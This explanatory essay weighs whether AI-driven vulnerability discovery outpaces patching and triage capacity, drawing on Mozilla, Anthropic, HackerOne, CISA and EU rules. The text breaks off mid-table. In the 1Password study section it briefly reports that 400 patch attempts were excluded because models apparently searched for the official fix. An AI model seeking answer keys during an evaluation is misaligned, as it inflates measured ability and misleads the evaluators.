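The same tools that find old flaws can check new code before it ships. In May, Mozilla planned to have its system examine each change as it entered the Firefox codebase, and expected this to work at least as well as searching whole files. Suppose AI-assisted developers write 120 flaws a month instead of 60, and a check before release catches half of them. Then 60 reach users, the same number as before. Developers still have to fix the 60 that the check catches, but they avoid the extra work of fixing flaws after release.

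A check can only catch flaws that the current model can find. Code that passes in 2026 may still contain flaws that a 2028 model will find. Checking before release should make future surges smaller, but it won't prevent them.

Programming languages can rule out some flaws. Rust, which Mozilla helped to develop, prevents many of the memory errors that are common in the older language C++. But Mozilla says it can't stop everything else to rewrite decades of C++ code, so Rust's benefits will come gradually as new code replaces old. Rust also doesn't prevent other kinds of flaw, such as a mistake about who may read a file.

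A change in design can have a similar effect without a rewrite. Researchers had found several ways to break out of Firefox's sandbox, which isolates websites from the rest of the computer, by tampering with objects called prototypes that other parts of the browser rely on. Mozilla froze the prototypes so that nobody could alter them, instead of fixing each case. It later found many failed attempts to escape this way in the AI system's logs, so the change had spared its developers an unknown number of separate repairs.

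Sistany describes Adam Chlipala's argument that formal proofs are worth the effort because each one permanently rules out a whole category of bug, whereas ordinary repairs remove bugs one at a time. Sistany agrees, but points out that someone still has to complete the proof or weaken the specification (the statement of what the program must do). A company in a hurry can weaken the specification, much as it can ship a product with known flaws. A proof also doesn't cover requirements that nobody thought to include in the specification.

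All of these methods take skilled work, most of it before release. They could reduce total hours if preventing a category of flaw takes less work than repeatedly fixing individual flaws of that kind, as it probably did with Firefox's prototypes.

### How to tell whether the supply is shrinking

Annual totals of published flaws can't show whether the supply is running down, because they depend on both how many flaws the software contains and how hard people look for them. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, proposed that if flaws were becoming scarcer, developers would fix fewer of them and the time between fixes would grow. But they found that the number of people committing fixes at Mozilla rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes, so a year with few fixes could mean that there were fewer flaws or that fewer people were working on them.

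A better test would keep the searcher the same. A project could save one model, fix its instructions and computing budget, and run it on the code every three months, counting the confirmed flaws in lines that hadn't changed since the previous run. This would add the measure of effort that Ozment and Schechter lacked to their method of dating flaws. Falling counts would show only that this model was running out of flaws it could find, so the project should also run each new model on the same old code. If each one found fewer flaws than the last for the same money, the code itself would be getting cleaner.

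Comparing two independent searches can give a rough estimate of what remains. Suppose one model finds 200 flaws in a program and another finds 100, and 40 appear on both lists. The second model has rediscovered 40 percent of its list, which suggests that the first had found about 40 percent of everything. The estimated total is

N = (200 × 100) / 40 = 500

The two models have found 260 different flaws, so about 240 remain. That estimate is probably too low, because both models will tend to find the same easy flaws. When a critic objected in 2004 that researchers often find the same bugs, Rescorla replied that the extent of rediscovery was an open question that needed more study. AI makes it much cheaper to study, but both models have to search the same unpatched version of the software. OpenAI's announcement included only previously unknown Firefox flaws, so it doesn't show the overlap. Running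 GPT-6 Cyber on the March version of Firefox would show how many of Mythos Preview's 271 flaws it also finds, provided it hadn't learned about them from published fixes.

The difficulty of the remaining flaws is another clue. In *On product vulnerability history and vulnerability complexity*, Christey (2006) suggested judging a program by who had audited it, how thoroughly, and how complex its newly found flaws were. His example was the mail program Sendmail, which had a terrible reputation even though its recent flaws were complex and hard to spot. For Firefox, Mozilla could publish how much computing each new flaw took to find and how many other flaws an attacker would have to combine with it. If both figures rose over several successive AI models while the number of flaws in old code fell, employers would have good reason to treat the surge as temporary and base their permanent staffing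 on the rate at which new code adds flaws.

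## Is fixing getting cheaper as fast as finding?

Whether the surge in flaws is temporary or permanent, the work it creates depends on how many human hours each flaw takes after discovery. The earlier examples mostly held that number constant. If AI also shortens repairs, the same staff can handle many more flaws.

Suppose g times as many flaws arrive and the team works the same total hours as before. To keep up, it has to cut the hours per flaw by

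1 − 1/g

If a team has 76 percent more flaws to fix, roughly the increase HackerOne reports, it needs to cut the work per flaw by 43 percent to keep its total workload the same, and if it has ten times as many, it needs to cut it by 90 percent.

### The price of each step

In their five-part cost model, Pesoli and colleagues, whose affiliations include two companies that sell security products, Bynario and Vanta, price each human step as a number of items times hours times wages. For validation, this is

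C_V = N_c × h_v × w_v

where N_c is the number of candidate reports, h_v is the hours needed to validate one, and w_v is the hourly cost of the person doing it. The later steps apply only to genuine flaws, so their number is N_c × π_s, where π_s is the share of reports that are genuine. The cost of each accepted fix is then the total for search, validation, patch preparation and maintainers' work, divided by the number of genuine flaws:

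C_accepted = (C_G + C_V + C_R + C_T) / (N_c × π_s)

This version leaves out C_I, the cost of establishing impact, because a team can fix a flaw without proving how much damage an attacker could do with it.

Anthropic's February search of Firefox provides some real numbers. Mozilla accepted 22 of its 112 reports as vulnerabilities, which makes π_s 19.6 percent, or about five reports for each accepted vulnerability and eight for each high-severity one. With the same assumed hours and wages as in the OpenBSD example, validation costs between

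112 × 0.5 × $100 = $5,600

and

112 × 2 × $250 = $56,000

That is $255 to $2,545 per accepted vulnerability. Anthropic hasn't published what the search cost. Pesoli and colleagues assume $5,000 to $20,000, or $227 to $909 per accepted vulnerability, so checking the reports could easily have cost as much as producing them. They call this a sensitivity check, not a measurement. Some of the time spent on the other 90 reports may also have been useful, since a report can describe an ordinary bug that isn't a vulnerability.

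Validation takes h_v/π_s hours of human time per genuine flaw, where h_v is the time needed to check one report and π_s is the share of reports that are genuine. Raising that share saves labor even if nobody checks reports any faster. At one hour per report, Firefox's 19.6 percent share works out to 5.1 hours per genuine flaw, compared with just over one hour if the share were 94 percent.

Anthropic's outside reviewers confirm about 94 percent of the findings they check, but Anthropic counts a finding as valid even if somebody has already reported it or the maintainers don't intend to fix it. Maintainers can reach very different conclusions. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives the curl project's verdicts on 34 of Anthropic's reports: 19 weren't vulnerabilities, six were low-severity vulnerabilities, and nine were still waiting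 for an assessment. The 25 assessed reports work out to about four per genuine flaw, not much better than Firefox in February. VulnCheck links these reports to a newer Anthropic service that can send findings without human review, so the 94 percent figure may not apply to them.

### What AI repair can do

An early Google system that used a language model to repair crashes found by fuzzers fixed 15 percent of the flaws it tried, according to Meta (2025). In the 2025 final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, the competing systems found 54 planted flaws and patched 43 of them. They also produced 11 patches for real flaws.

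Newer research systems produce a "plausible" patch for more than 80 percent of the flaws in some benchmarks, according to Sistany. Vendors of commercial tools advertise that developers accept 60 to 70 percent of the tools' fixes. *Can AI find and repair insecure code?* reports that combined detection and repair rates rose from roughly 50 percent in experiments from October 2024 to between 75 and 80 percent in experiments from September 2025.

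A patch is called plausible if it stops the known attack and passes the program's existing tests. But those tests mostly check that the program does what its users want, and may not include a slightly different attack. Sistany also points out that the benchmarks use flaws that someone has already located and can trigger on demand, which were already the cheapest to repair.

1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) reports a harder test. Researchers at the password manager company had OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 write patches for six recently disclosed flaws in programs including Chrome and the Linux kernel. They analyzed 6,080 attempts after excluding 400 in which the model appeared to have looked for the official fix.

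| Outcome | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the flaw without side effects | 26.0% |
| Fixed the flaw but wrongly changed other behavior | 20.1% |
| Left the flaw open, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

Carefully checked guidance about the flaw and its fix raised the share of clean fixes only slightly, to 31 percent, while incorrect guidance reduced it to 15 percent. More than a third of the patches that fixed the flaw were fragile. For a flaw in Spring AI, for example, the models often filtered out certain characters before they reached an unsafe part of the program instead of replacing that part, which stops the known attack but may not stop other attacks.

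The 26 percent figure is probably much too low for ordinary flaws. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, the full paper on the experiment, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet say they deliberately chose flaws whose official fixes changed several files, functions or code paths. The median fix for a syzbot bug, by contrast, changed five lines in one file. The models did most of the grading, and results varied widely between the six flaws. 1Password acknowledges that its default settings and cost limits may have held the models back. Both companies have since released stronger models.

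The costs are more revealing. One attempt, including automated validation, cost an average of $2.11 with ChatGPT-5.5 and $2.81 with Opus 4.8. At a 26 percent success rate, a clean patch takes about four attempts, or roughly $8 to $11. But somebody has to work out which of the four is the clean one. If that takes an hour per patch at Pesoli and colleagues' wages, it costs about $385 to $960, dozens of times as much as generating the patches. (The calculation treats every attempt as equally likely to succeed, whereas for the hardest flaws the models might never produce a clean patch.)

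Anthropic told 1Password that generating patches has outpaced verifying them. Anthropic recommends verifying a patch by running the software instead of just reading the code, and keeping experts as the final reviewers for now. Companies have built human review into their repair products. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic's Claude Security tool suggests a fix for each finding and that a person has to approve it before deployment. Google DeepMind's repair agent, CodeMender, had contributed 72 fixes to open-source projects by October 2025, and researchers reviewed each one before submitting it.

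### From a draft to a protected machine

Benchmark success rates measure only the drafting of a patch, which protects nobody until a maintainer merges it, the project releases it and users install it. Sistany argues that most of the expense comes after drafting, in working out what else the change might break, adapting it to each supported version, scheduling a release and getting customers to upgrade. Writing code doesn't solve any of these problems. When writing the patch is the hardest step, the flaw is usually architectural, which is the kind AI is worst at repairing.

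He concludes that cheaper patches can't offset cheaper discovery unless writing the patch is the bottleneck in the repair. He acknowledges that he has argued this, not measured it. He knows of no published breakdown of what each part of a fix costs, and his conclusion would be wrong if writing the patch turned out to be most of the cost.

To see what depends on this, suppose a fix takes ten hours:

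- two to validate the report
- three to write the patch
- three to review and test it
- two to release it

If AI writes the patch without using any human time, the fix takes seven hours and the same staff can fix 43 percent more flaws, which isn't enough to keep up with a 76 percent increase. If AI also halves the time for validation and review, the fix takes four and a half hours and the staff can fix more than twice as many flaws. Tools that help people trust a patch could therefore matter more than tools that write better patches. Sistany thinks AI could make progress on predicting side effects and adapting patches to older versions, but says researchers give these problems far less attention than writing patches.

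### Known flaws, known fixes

How thoroughly and quickly businesses install other companies' patches gives some idea of how the later steps are going. Verizon's 2026 data breach report tracked the exploited flaws in CISA's KEV catalogue at more than 13,000 organizations. They had fully fixed only 26 percent of those flaws in 2025, down from 38 percent a year earlier, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). CyberScoop reports that the median time to fully patch a flaw rose from 32 days to 43. Sistany adds that the share of flaws on which no fixing had started rose from 12 to 16 percent.

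Help Net Security notes that the data predates the surge in AI vulnerability research, so AI discovery didn't cause this. But the data does show that many companies had no spare capacity when the surge began.

The security company Qualys supplied data for Verizon's report. In *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, Abbasi (2026) attributes the decline to a growing workload. Qualys counts each flaw once for every affected machine, and by this measure the number of known exploited flaws to fix rose 78 percent in a year, from 295.8 million to 527.3 million. Among the flaws that were closed, the median time to close one stayed at nine days, but the share of all these flaws still open four weeks after CISA listed them rose from 27 to 35 percent.

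Abbasi concludes that companies have reached a limit that more staff or tools can't overcome, and that they need automatic remediation, which Qualys sells. Judging by his own figures, the limit seems less rigid. If 27 percent were still open after four weeks in 2024, companies had closed about 216 million within four weeks. In 2025 they closed about 343 million in the same time, 59 percent more. Over the four years he covers, closures within four weeks grew about ninefold, while the workload grew 7.7-fold. Some of this growth may only reflect Qualys monitoring more machines, and automatic updates probably account for many of the closures. But companies were clearly fixing much more than before, even though they fell behind in 2025.

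HackerOne's customers have fallen further behind on fixing reported flaws. Reports on the platform rose 76 percent, but the number of flaws customers fixed rose only 19 percent, according to *The Vulnerability Apocalypse Is a Remediation Crisis* (Rice, 2026). About a quarter of reports were valid, as before, so the number of fixes per valid finding fell by about a third. The share of findings rated high or critical also rose, to 32 percent from 26 to 28 percent in the past. Rice co-founded HackerOne, and his post ends by promoting its validation product.

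Qualys mostly tracks machines waiting for a patch that a software maker has already released, and one automatic update can close thousands of entries. HackerOne's customers usually have to repair their own software, which would explain the difference between the two companies' customers. The comparison is rough, but it suggests installing fixes is easier to scale up than making them.

HackerOne also provides some evidence that AI can reduce the work of validation. Its AI system does the initial sorting, looks for duplicates and helps human analysts validate reports. Rice says the company couldn't process the current volume without this investment. The platform received 46,947 reports in March, which would have required about 350 full-time staff that month if each report took a person an hour.

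### 217 fixes or 629?

The best-documented campaign is Anthropic's search of open-source software, but the company and the campaign's critics give very different figures for how many flaws maintainers have fixed. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports VulnCheck's count from Anthropic's public ledger. On 2 November, the ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed, another 4,866 as reported to maintainers and 193 as not yet reported. On the same day, Anthropic's dashboard listed 629 as patched by maintainers.

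Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared the two counts of fixed flaws. The dashboard's 629, about 12 percent of everything reported, includes any reported flaw for which the maintainers have since released a fix, whether or not they answered the report. The 217, about 4 percent, are the ledger entries marked "fixed". VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and Anthropic sells a tool that scans for flaws, so neither is a neutral judge of the campaign. But 629 is the better estimate of how many flaws maintainers have fixed, because it comes closer to counting all of them.

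The choice between the dashboard and the ledger also affects the trend. Between September and November, the dashboard's count of patched flaws rose by 208 while the ledger's rose by 15, so maintainers were still fixing about a hundred flaws a month. The September totals, 421 on the dashboard and 202 in the ledger, come from Patrick Garrity's post that month, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). VulnCheck, where Garrity is a researcher, says Anthropic added only 15 fixes over the period and nearly 12,000 findings, and Poireault quotes him as saying that fixes have stalled.

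Anthropic reported flaws much faster than maintainers patched them. According to the dashboard text quoted by Openwall (2026), it had reported 1,596 flaws by 22 May, and maintainers had patched 97. Over the next five months or so, Anthropic reported another 3,491 and maintainers patched another 532, or about 21 reports and three patches a day. Delay alone can't explain a gap that size, although the latest reports were too new for many to have been fixed.

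Many findings don't reach a maintainer. By November, Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidates, and outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them. Anthropic calls this human review "the rate limiting step". In response, it let projects sign up for reports straight from the model, as described in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Anthropic's guide, *OSS Scanner*, says the service is meant for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws.

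This removes a delay but doesn't necessarily reduce the work. In the cost model, C_V moves from Anthropic's paid contractors to maintainers it doesn't pay. Total hours could even increase, since the contractors would have discarded some false reports before anyone else saw them.

Some of the extra work is already visible. In November Anthropic lowered its count of reported findings because many duplicated its other findings (*About this dashboard*, 2026). Someone presumably had to read at least some of the duplicates before anyone noticed. Claude's severity ratings also tend to be too high. Garrity found that, among findings rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5 percent as high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3 percent that way. A maintainer who can't rely on the ratings has to assess each report to find the urgent ones.

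By November, maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of the 5,087 reports, or 71 percent. An acknowledgment might be just a line of thanks, but this rate suggests that most reports were read and that maintainers mainly lacked time to assess and repair the flaws.

Cornelißen offers a small counterexample from KIberschutz, his AI service for finding vulnerabilities. It has reported 120 findings to 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80 percent of them. That is about eight reports per project, nearly the same as Anthropic's average of 7.5, so the number of reports per project doesn't explain the difference in fix rates. Cornelißen credits double-checking every finding and sending evidence that the maintainer can reproduce. The projects may have been more responsive, or the flaws easier to fix, and he has a reason to present his service favorably. But his explanation fits what happened with fuzzing,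 where developers fixed most bugs they could reproduce and few that they couldn't.

### How Mozilla fixed 423 flaws in a month

Firefox shows that an organization can sharply increase its number of security fixes. It had 423 in April, roughly 20 times the monthly average for 2025. The jump was sudden, with 61 fixes in February and 76 in March, according to monthly figures reproduced by Willison.

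Mozilla's earlier attempts to check its code with language models produced too many false alarms to be practical. The system it built after Anthropic's February reports writes and runs a test for each suspected flaw, and dismisses the ones it can't reproduce. Mozilla built the system on its existing fuzzing infrastructure and connected it to its existing tools for removing duplicates, tracking bugs and releasing fixes. Firefox engineers who received the findings helped adjust it. Mozilla says this part has to be designed for each project, since it depends on the project's code, tools and procedures.

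Nearly all the work stayed inside Mozilla, since only 41 of April's 423 fixes were for flaws reported by outsiders. The system found about 345 of the rest, so those arrived in a form Mozilla had designed for its own engineers. Mozilla also rates memory errors without testing whether an attack would work, which removes most of C_I. Maintainers who have to choose which flaws to fix can't skip that test so easily.

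AI repair doesn't seem to explain the jump. Mozilla credits the models with finding flaws and producing tests, but describes people writing and reviewing the patches. If 100 of the people who contributed code had spent an entire working month only on April's fixes, each fix would have taken about 31 hours, not counting the work of people who handled triage, testing and releases. Mozilla hasn't published the real figure, but it is probably a good deal lower, because the contributors presumably did other work too and the effort lasted longer than a month.

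Unlike most open-source projects, Mozilla had a large paid staff who knew the code and whom managers could take off other tasks. It had also invested in testing for years. A volunteer project with two maintainers could copy the search system fairly easily, but it couldn't reassign a hundred engineers to fix the bugs.

### The step that limits output

The scarcest resource for open-source projects is now the time of people who can judge whether a report is real and whether a patch is safe. Cheaper search and repair both increase demand for this labor, because people must check every additional report or draft patch. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* treats human capacity for triage as completely fixed, so that any extra reports become backlog. This is nearly true for volunteers but wrong for Mozilla, which raised its output by reassigning people. Software companies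 seem to face the same limit less severely, since they can do more review if they are willing to delay other work.

For organizations that install other companies' patches, much of the delay is waiting rather than labor. If a hospital can restart a server only on the first Sunday of the month, an update may wait four weeks and then take 20 minutes. Hiring another technician wouldn't shorten the wait. Abbasi reports that Verizon's researchers think patching may have a natural speed limit, which they attribute to human triage, scheduled maintenance windows and approvals. Only some of that delay is labor, so the rise from 32 days to 43 doesn't mean each patch took a third more hours of work. Testing updates and repairing the machines where they fail take labor, but no one has published how much of the delay they account for.

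The effort needed to draft a simple patch has probably fallen about as sharply as the effort needed to find a flaw. The effort needed to confirm that a flaw is real or that a patch works has fallen much less. HackerOne's triage and Mozilla's automatic tests show that AI can reduce that effort too, at least where a computer can check the answer by running the program. Pesoli and colleagues propose that AI search campaigns track this progress by publishing the number of accepted fixes per hour of maintainers' time. If that number rose as fast as the number of genuine findings, maintainers could keep up without working longer hours. None of the campaigns described here has published it.

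## Who pays for the extra work?

A confirmed flaw in any software adds to the work that needs doing, but it adds to paid work only if someone pays for it. A company may pay because an attack would cost more than the repair, or because a law or contract requires it to. If nobody pays, either volunteers do the work or it doesn't get done.

### The 37 percent rule

The best-known model of how much a company should spend comes from Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*. It describes a company deciding how much to add to its existing protection for one set of information, such as a customer list. The decision depends on three quantities:

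- λ is the money the company loses if someone breaks in.
- t is the probability that someone attacks.
- v is the probability that an attack succeeds if the company spends nothing more.

Gordon and Loeb write L for t × λ, so the expected loss is vL. Spending z dollars lowers an attack's chance of success from v to S(z, v). They assume that each extra dollar helps less than the one before, and that no amount of money makes the information perfectly safe. The net benefit of spending z is

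[v − S(z, v)] × L − z

The company should stop when one more dollar would reduce the expected loss by less than a dollar. In one of the two families of functions they study, S = v / (αz + 1)^β, where α and β measure how much protection the money buys. If β is 1, the best amount to spend is

z* = (√(αvL) − 1) / α

For example, if α is 0.00001, L is $400,000 and v is 0.5, the expected loss is $200,000 and the company should spend $41,421, about 21 percent of that loss. It would still face an expected loss of $141,421, but any further spending would exceed the loss it prevented. A company that knowingly leaves many flaws unfixed may therefore be spending the right amount for its own interests.

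Gordon and Loeb proved that in both families the best amount to spend never exceeds 1/e, or about 37 percent, of the expected loss. *Investing in Cybersecurity* notes that mathematicians later extended the result to many other functions. The limit doesn't always hold, because fixed costs, such as a tool's minimum annual fee, can push the share higher, and relaxing one of the mathematical conditions can raise the ceiling to as much as 100 percent. Gordon and Loeb also exclude catastrophic losses, which a company might pay extra to avoid.

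### What AI does to the budget

If AI makes attacks twice as likely, t doubles and the expected loss in the example rises to $400,000. The best spending rises to $100,000, about 2.4 times as much as before. Doubling t can also justify spending by a company that was spending nothing. With the same α, an expected loss of $90,000 doesn't justify any extra protection, but an expected loss of $180,000 justifies spending about $34,000.

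AI also gives defenders more protection for their money, which raises α. Applying the formula to a tenfold improvement gives the following budgets.

| Expected loss | Protection per dollar | Best spending | Share of expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | As before | $41,421 | 21% |
| $400,000 | As before | $100,000 | 25% |
| $200,000 | Ten times as much | $34,721 | 17% |
| $400,000 | Ten times as much | $53,246 | 13% |

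A smaller improvement can raise the best budget instead. If α only doubles and the danger stays the same, the best budget rises to $50,000, because protection that used to be too expensive is now worth buying. With further improvement, it eventually falls. Total labor in the earlier model could similarly rise or fall, depending on elasticity.

The budget also has to cover the AI tools. If the company in the last row spent half its $53,246 on AI, it would have $26,623 left for people. That is less than it spent on people before, assuming the original $41,421 all went to labor.

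More danger doesn't always justify more spending. In Gordon and Loeb's other family of functions, S = v^(αz + 1), very vulnerable information is too expensive to protect. With α and L as in the first example, the company should spend money only if v is between roughly 0.1 and 0.7. If AI made an old system so easy to break into that v rose to 0.8, the best amount of extra spending under this model would be zero, and the company might do better to retire the system.

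In September 2026, the University of Maryland's *Smith Researchers Produce New Framework for Smarter Cybersecurity Budgeting* (2026) announced a paper by Gordon, Loeb and Lei Zhou that applies the model to AI-driven attacks. They still recommend a general ceiling of 37 percent, and advise companies to keep updating their estimates of the danger. They also say real budgets may be too low because nobody sees the money saved by preventing an attack, and because the finance chief who controls the budget often isn't the person responsible for security.

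Another reason is that much of the damage falls on customers and business partners. If customers in the first example also face an expected loss of $200,000, spending $100,000 would be best for the company and its customers combined, but a company that considers only its own losses will spend $41,421. It would fix more flaws if it had to pay for all the damage.

### How many flaws do attackers use?

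The main evidence against a large increase in spending is that attackers have used only about 1 percent of the flaws published in 2025, according to VulnCheck (2026).

So far, AI discovery hasn't raised the share of published flaws that attackers exploit. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) counted 495 flaws with first evidence of use in attacks between January and June, equal to 1.4 percent of the number published in the same period. That figure peaked at 2.7 percent in late 2023. Some of the 495 were older flaws, so it isn't quite the share of new flaws that attackers used. Compared with the previous six months, the number of published flaws grew by 45 percent and the number newly exploited by 10 percent. Of 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI's help, attackers had used 14, or 1.3 percent.

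If a 10 percent rise in exploited flaws meant a 10 percent rise in expected loss, the best budget in the first example would grow from $41,421 to $48,324, or about 17 percent. The estimate is rough because one flaw can lead to thousands of attacks or only one. Still, a 17 percent increase would justify much less hiring than the 45 percent growth in published flaws seems to.

These figures support fixing only a few flaws, but someone still has to identify them. Suppose a company has 1,000 flaws, ranking each takes 15 minutes, and fixing one takes ten hours. If it could identify the 14 that attackers will use, it would spend 250 hours on ranking and 140 on repairs. If the number of flaws then rose by 45 percent and the number exploited by 10 percent, ranking would take about 363 hours and repairs 154. In practice the company would fix more than 14, because no ranking is that accurate. Ranking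 would still take up much of the paid work unless AI made it faster.

Garrity warns that evidence of an attack often appears months or years after a flaw is published, so the 2026 figures will probably rise. Attackers may also be getting faster. The median time from publication to the first evidence of an attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. Patching may help keep the share low, since attackers have less reason to use a flaw that most people have fixed. If companies stopped patching because of the 1 percent figure, the share might rise.

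### Deadlines for federal agencies

US federal agencies have less freedom to decide what is worth fixing. CISA's June directive, Binding Operational Directive 26-04, sets deadlines for civilian agencies using four yes-or-no questions about each flaw, which makes 16 possible combinations. Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026), a guide from a company that sells vulnerability scanners, describes the deadlines as follows:

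- **Three days, with a forensic check for intruders:** flaws that attackers are known to have used and that give them total control of the machine.
- **Three days:** certain other dangerous combinations, such as a flaw in a publicly exposed machine that gives total control through an attack that can run automatically.
- **14 days:** most other flaws known to have been used in attacks, and several risky combinations without a known attack.
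- **60 days:** less dangerous flaws, such as one that gives partial control of an unexposed machine through an automated attack.
- **The next major upgrade:** flaws for which all four answers are no.

At the agency CISA studied, about 1 percent of flaws were emergencies, up to 39 percent had to be fixed within 14 or 60 days, and the others could wait for an upgrade. Most of the compulsory fixing is therefore probably in the 14- or 60-day group. CISA does some of the triage for every agency by publishing the answers to three of the questions, so each agency has to determine only whether its own machine is exposed.

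The clock can start before anyone has attacked. Sistany explains that it starts when CISA adds a flaw to its KEV catalogue or when an agency records the flaw on one of its own machines, whichever comes first. This is the only rule he examined that requires an organization to act because of what it has found itself. He thinks it can work because agencies already send scan results to CISA automatically, so CISA would notice if one of them scanned less to avoid the work.

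The directive therefore requires both fixes and a process for making them, though an agency can sometimes get more time by taking a machine off the internet. The directive also creates work that has little to do with writing or installing patches. CISA's guidance recommends that agencies decide within two hours of a new KEV entry whether they need a forensic check, preserve evidence within a day, and finish a report within three days, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive*. An agency needs investigators on call to do this, even if it rarely uses them.

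Agencies have to meet the new deadlines in every case from about 7 December 2026, according to *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity* (Mascellino, 2026). Denis Calderone of the security firm Suzu Labs told Mascellino he wonders who will make sure that agencies really assess their risks, given deep cuts to CISA's budget and staff. An agency that gets no extra money to meet the deadlines has to take people off other work, hire fewer people elsewhere or miss some deadlines.

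Some private companies will have to pay too. The directive binds contractors only if their contracts require it, but it requires agencies to check whether those contracts need changing. FedRAMP (2026), the program that approves cloud services for federal use, is making matching rules mandatory by 7 December. Cloud companies may pass the cost on to taxpayers by charging agencies more.

### Europe's rules for manufacturers

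The EU's Cyber Resilience Act applies to companies that make software and connected devices, from routers to toys. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are using a flaw in their product, and a full notification within 72 hours. They must also send a final report within 14 days of having a fix or other corrective measure, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting.

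Finding a flaw, however serious, doesn't trigger this duty. *CRA reporting obligations*, by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, says the reporting period starts only when the manufacturer has reliable evidence of an attack. The hypothetical company that shipped a product with 280 known flaws would have nothing to report until somebody used one of them.

Reporting by itself probably won't create many jobs. If each of the 495 flaws in Garrity's count led to 20 hours of reporting work, the total would be 9,900 hours over six months, enough for about a dozen full-time people across the industry. The true figure could be several times higher, because a flaw in a shared component may require reports from many manufacturers. The duty also covers old products that manufacturers no longer support. Manufacturers will need someone available at short notice to judge whether an attack has happened, but that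 person may already work there.

The heavier duties start on 11 December 2027. Sistany describes the Act's rules on handling vulnerabilities as process obligations, meaning a company must have and follow a procedure but doesn't have to fix a particular flaw before a particular release. The Act's text, reproduced in Danish Standards' *Essential Cybersecurity Requirements* (2025), seems to go further. It requires products to go on sale "without known exploitable vulnerabilities", where applicable and on the basis of a risk assessment. That could force some companies to fix flaws they would otherwise have shipped, though they may argue that a flaw isn't exploitable in their product.

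| Rule | What triggers it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| US directive 26-04 | An entry in the KEV catalogue, or an agency recording the flaw on its own machine | A fix by a deadline, or at the next major upgrade |
| EU Act, since September 2026 | Reliable evidence that attackers are using the flaw | Reports |
| EU Act, from December 2027 | Putting a product on the market, or learning of a flaw during its support period | No known exploitable flaws at sale, subject to risk assessment, and a process for handling later ones |

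Breaking the reporting rules can cost a manufacturer up to €15 million or 2.5 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Authorities can also order it to withdraw the product. In Gordon and Loeb's model, penalties like these increase the manufacturer's potential loss and therefore the amount it should spend on security.

A compliance specialist told Sistany that manufacturers would fix flaws early to avoid having to report attacks later. Sistany agrees that this incentive could change which flaws manufacturers fix first, but argues that it doesn't give them more staff. This objection is weaker over several years, because a company that fears a large fine has a reason to hire.

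Sistany also worries that a rule about known flaws discourages companies from looking for them. From 2027, a manufacturer could reduce its legal risk by searching its own code less thoroughly, and regulators have no independent record of what it finds. But outsiders with AI tools can search many of the same products, so a company that avoided looking might only learn about the flaws later, from someone else.

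### Work for people nobody pays

The 2027 rules may also create more work for volunteers. According to Addleshaw Goddard, a manufacturer that finds a flaw in a third-party component will have to report it to whoever maintains that component, and many components are open-source libraries. Companies could save maintainers hours of work by sending a tested patch with the report, but forwarding raw scanner output would add to the backlog.

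According to ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026), open-source stewards, such as foundations that support particular projects, must report exploited flaws to the extent that they are involved in developing the product.

Repairing the whole backlog might cost less than its size suggests. Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings by early November. If each took ten hours to handle, the total would be 50,870 hours, or about 32 people working full time for a year. At $100 to $250 an hour, that comes to between $5.1 million and $12.7 million. The real total could be lower, because some reports are duplicates or false and take less time.

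Turning that money into repairs would be harder. A typical project, with about 7.5 reports, would need 75 hours of work, which is too little to justify hiring someone. A maintainer with a full-time job elsewhere may not have 75 spare hours, even if paid. A donor could instead pay a shared team to move between projects, but its members would have to learn each codebase, and the maintainers would still need to review their patches.

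Existing support, such as Anthropic's payments to outside reviewers and Google's OSS-Fuzz rewards, often pays for finding and checking flaws instead of fixing them.

The curl project has tried to reduce the number of reports. It ended its bug bounty in January 2026 after a flood of AI-generated submissions, according to Oyama, Kamba and Ota (2026) in *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era*. Without a reward, people have less reason to send reports they haven't checked, but skilled researchers also have less reason to help. Months earlier, curl's maintainer had acknowledged that even a smaller reward would put off some skilled researchers. Ending the bounty didn't reduce the load enough, so curl changed its routine again in October.

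### Bounties get harder to claim

Companies with bug bounties do pay for findings, but many reports still cost them more to check than they are worth. Bugcrowd's queue grew by 334 percent in three weeks, Oyama and colleagues report. Some companies have changed what they pay, as Google did for Chrome and Android in April. Platforms and individual programs have also made it harder to submit a report:

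- Immunefi limits new researchers to one report a day until they have earned a payment.
- Cantina takes a deposit with each report and keeps it if the report is spam.
- Code4rena limits submissions from researchers with a poor record.
- Bugcrowd announced permanent bans in March 2026 for people who send large numbers of low-effort reports.
- GitHub's own program began requiring a working demonstration of each flaw in May.
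- The Node.js program stopped accepting reports from researchers without a record on HackerOne.

Oyama and colleagues built a model to test whether such rules help the companies they are supposed to protect. A company sets a bounty, then researchers join if their expected earnings cover the trouble of taking part. Researchers and attackers race to find the same severe flaws. The company's cost is

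C = K × (m × P_b × D + n × P_e × p) + β × n × a

K is the chance that a severe flaw remains when the software is released. There are m attackers, each with chance P_b of finding the flaw first, and n researchers, each with chance P_e. D is the damage from an attack, p is the bounty, a is each researcher's search effort, and β is the triage work that each unit of effort creates. Stricter entry rules reduce n but don't change m, because attackers don't submit reports.

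With the bounty unchanged, one set of example values gives these results.

| | Looser rules | Stricter rules |
|---|---|---|
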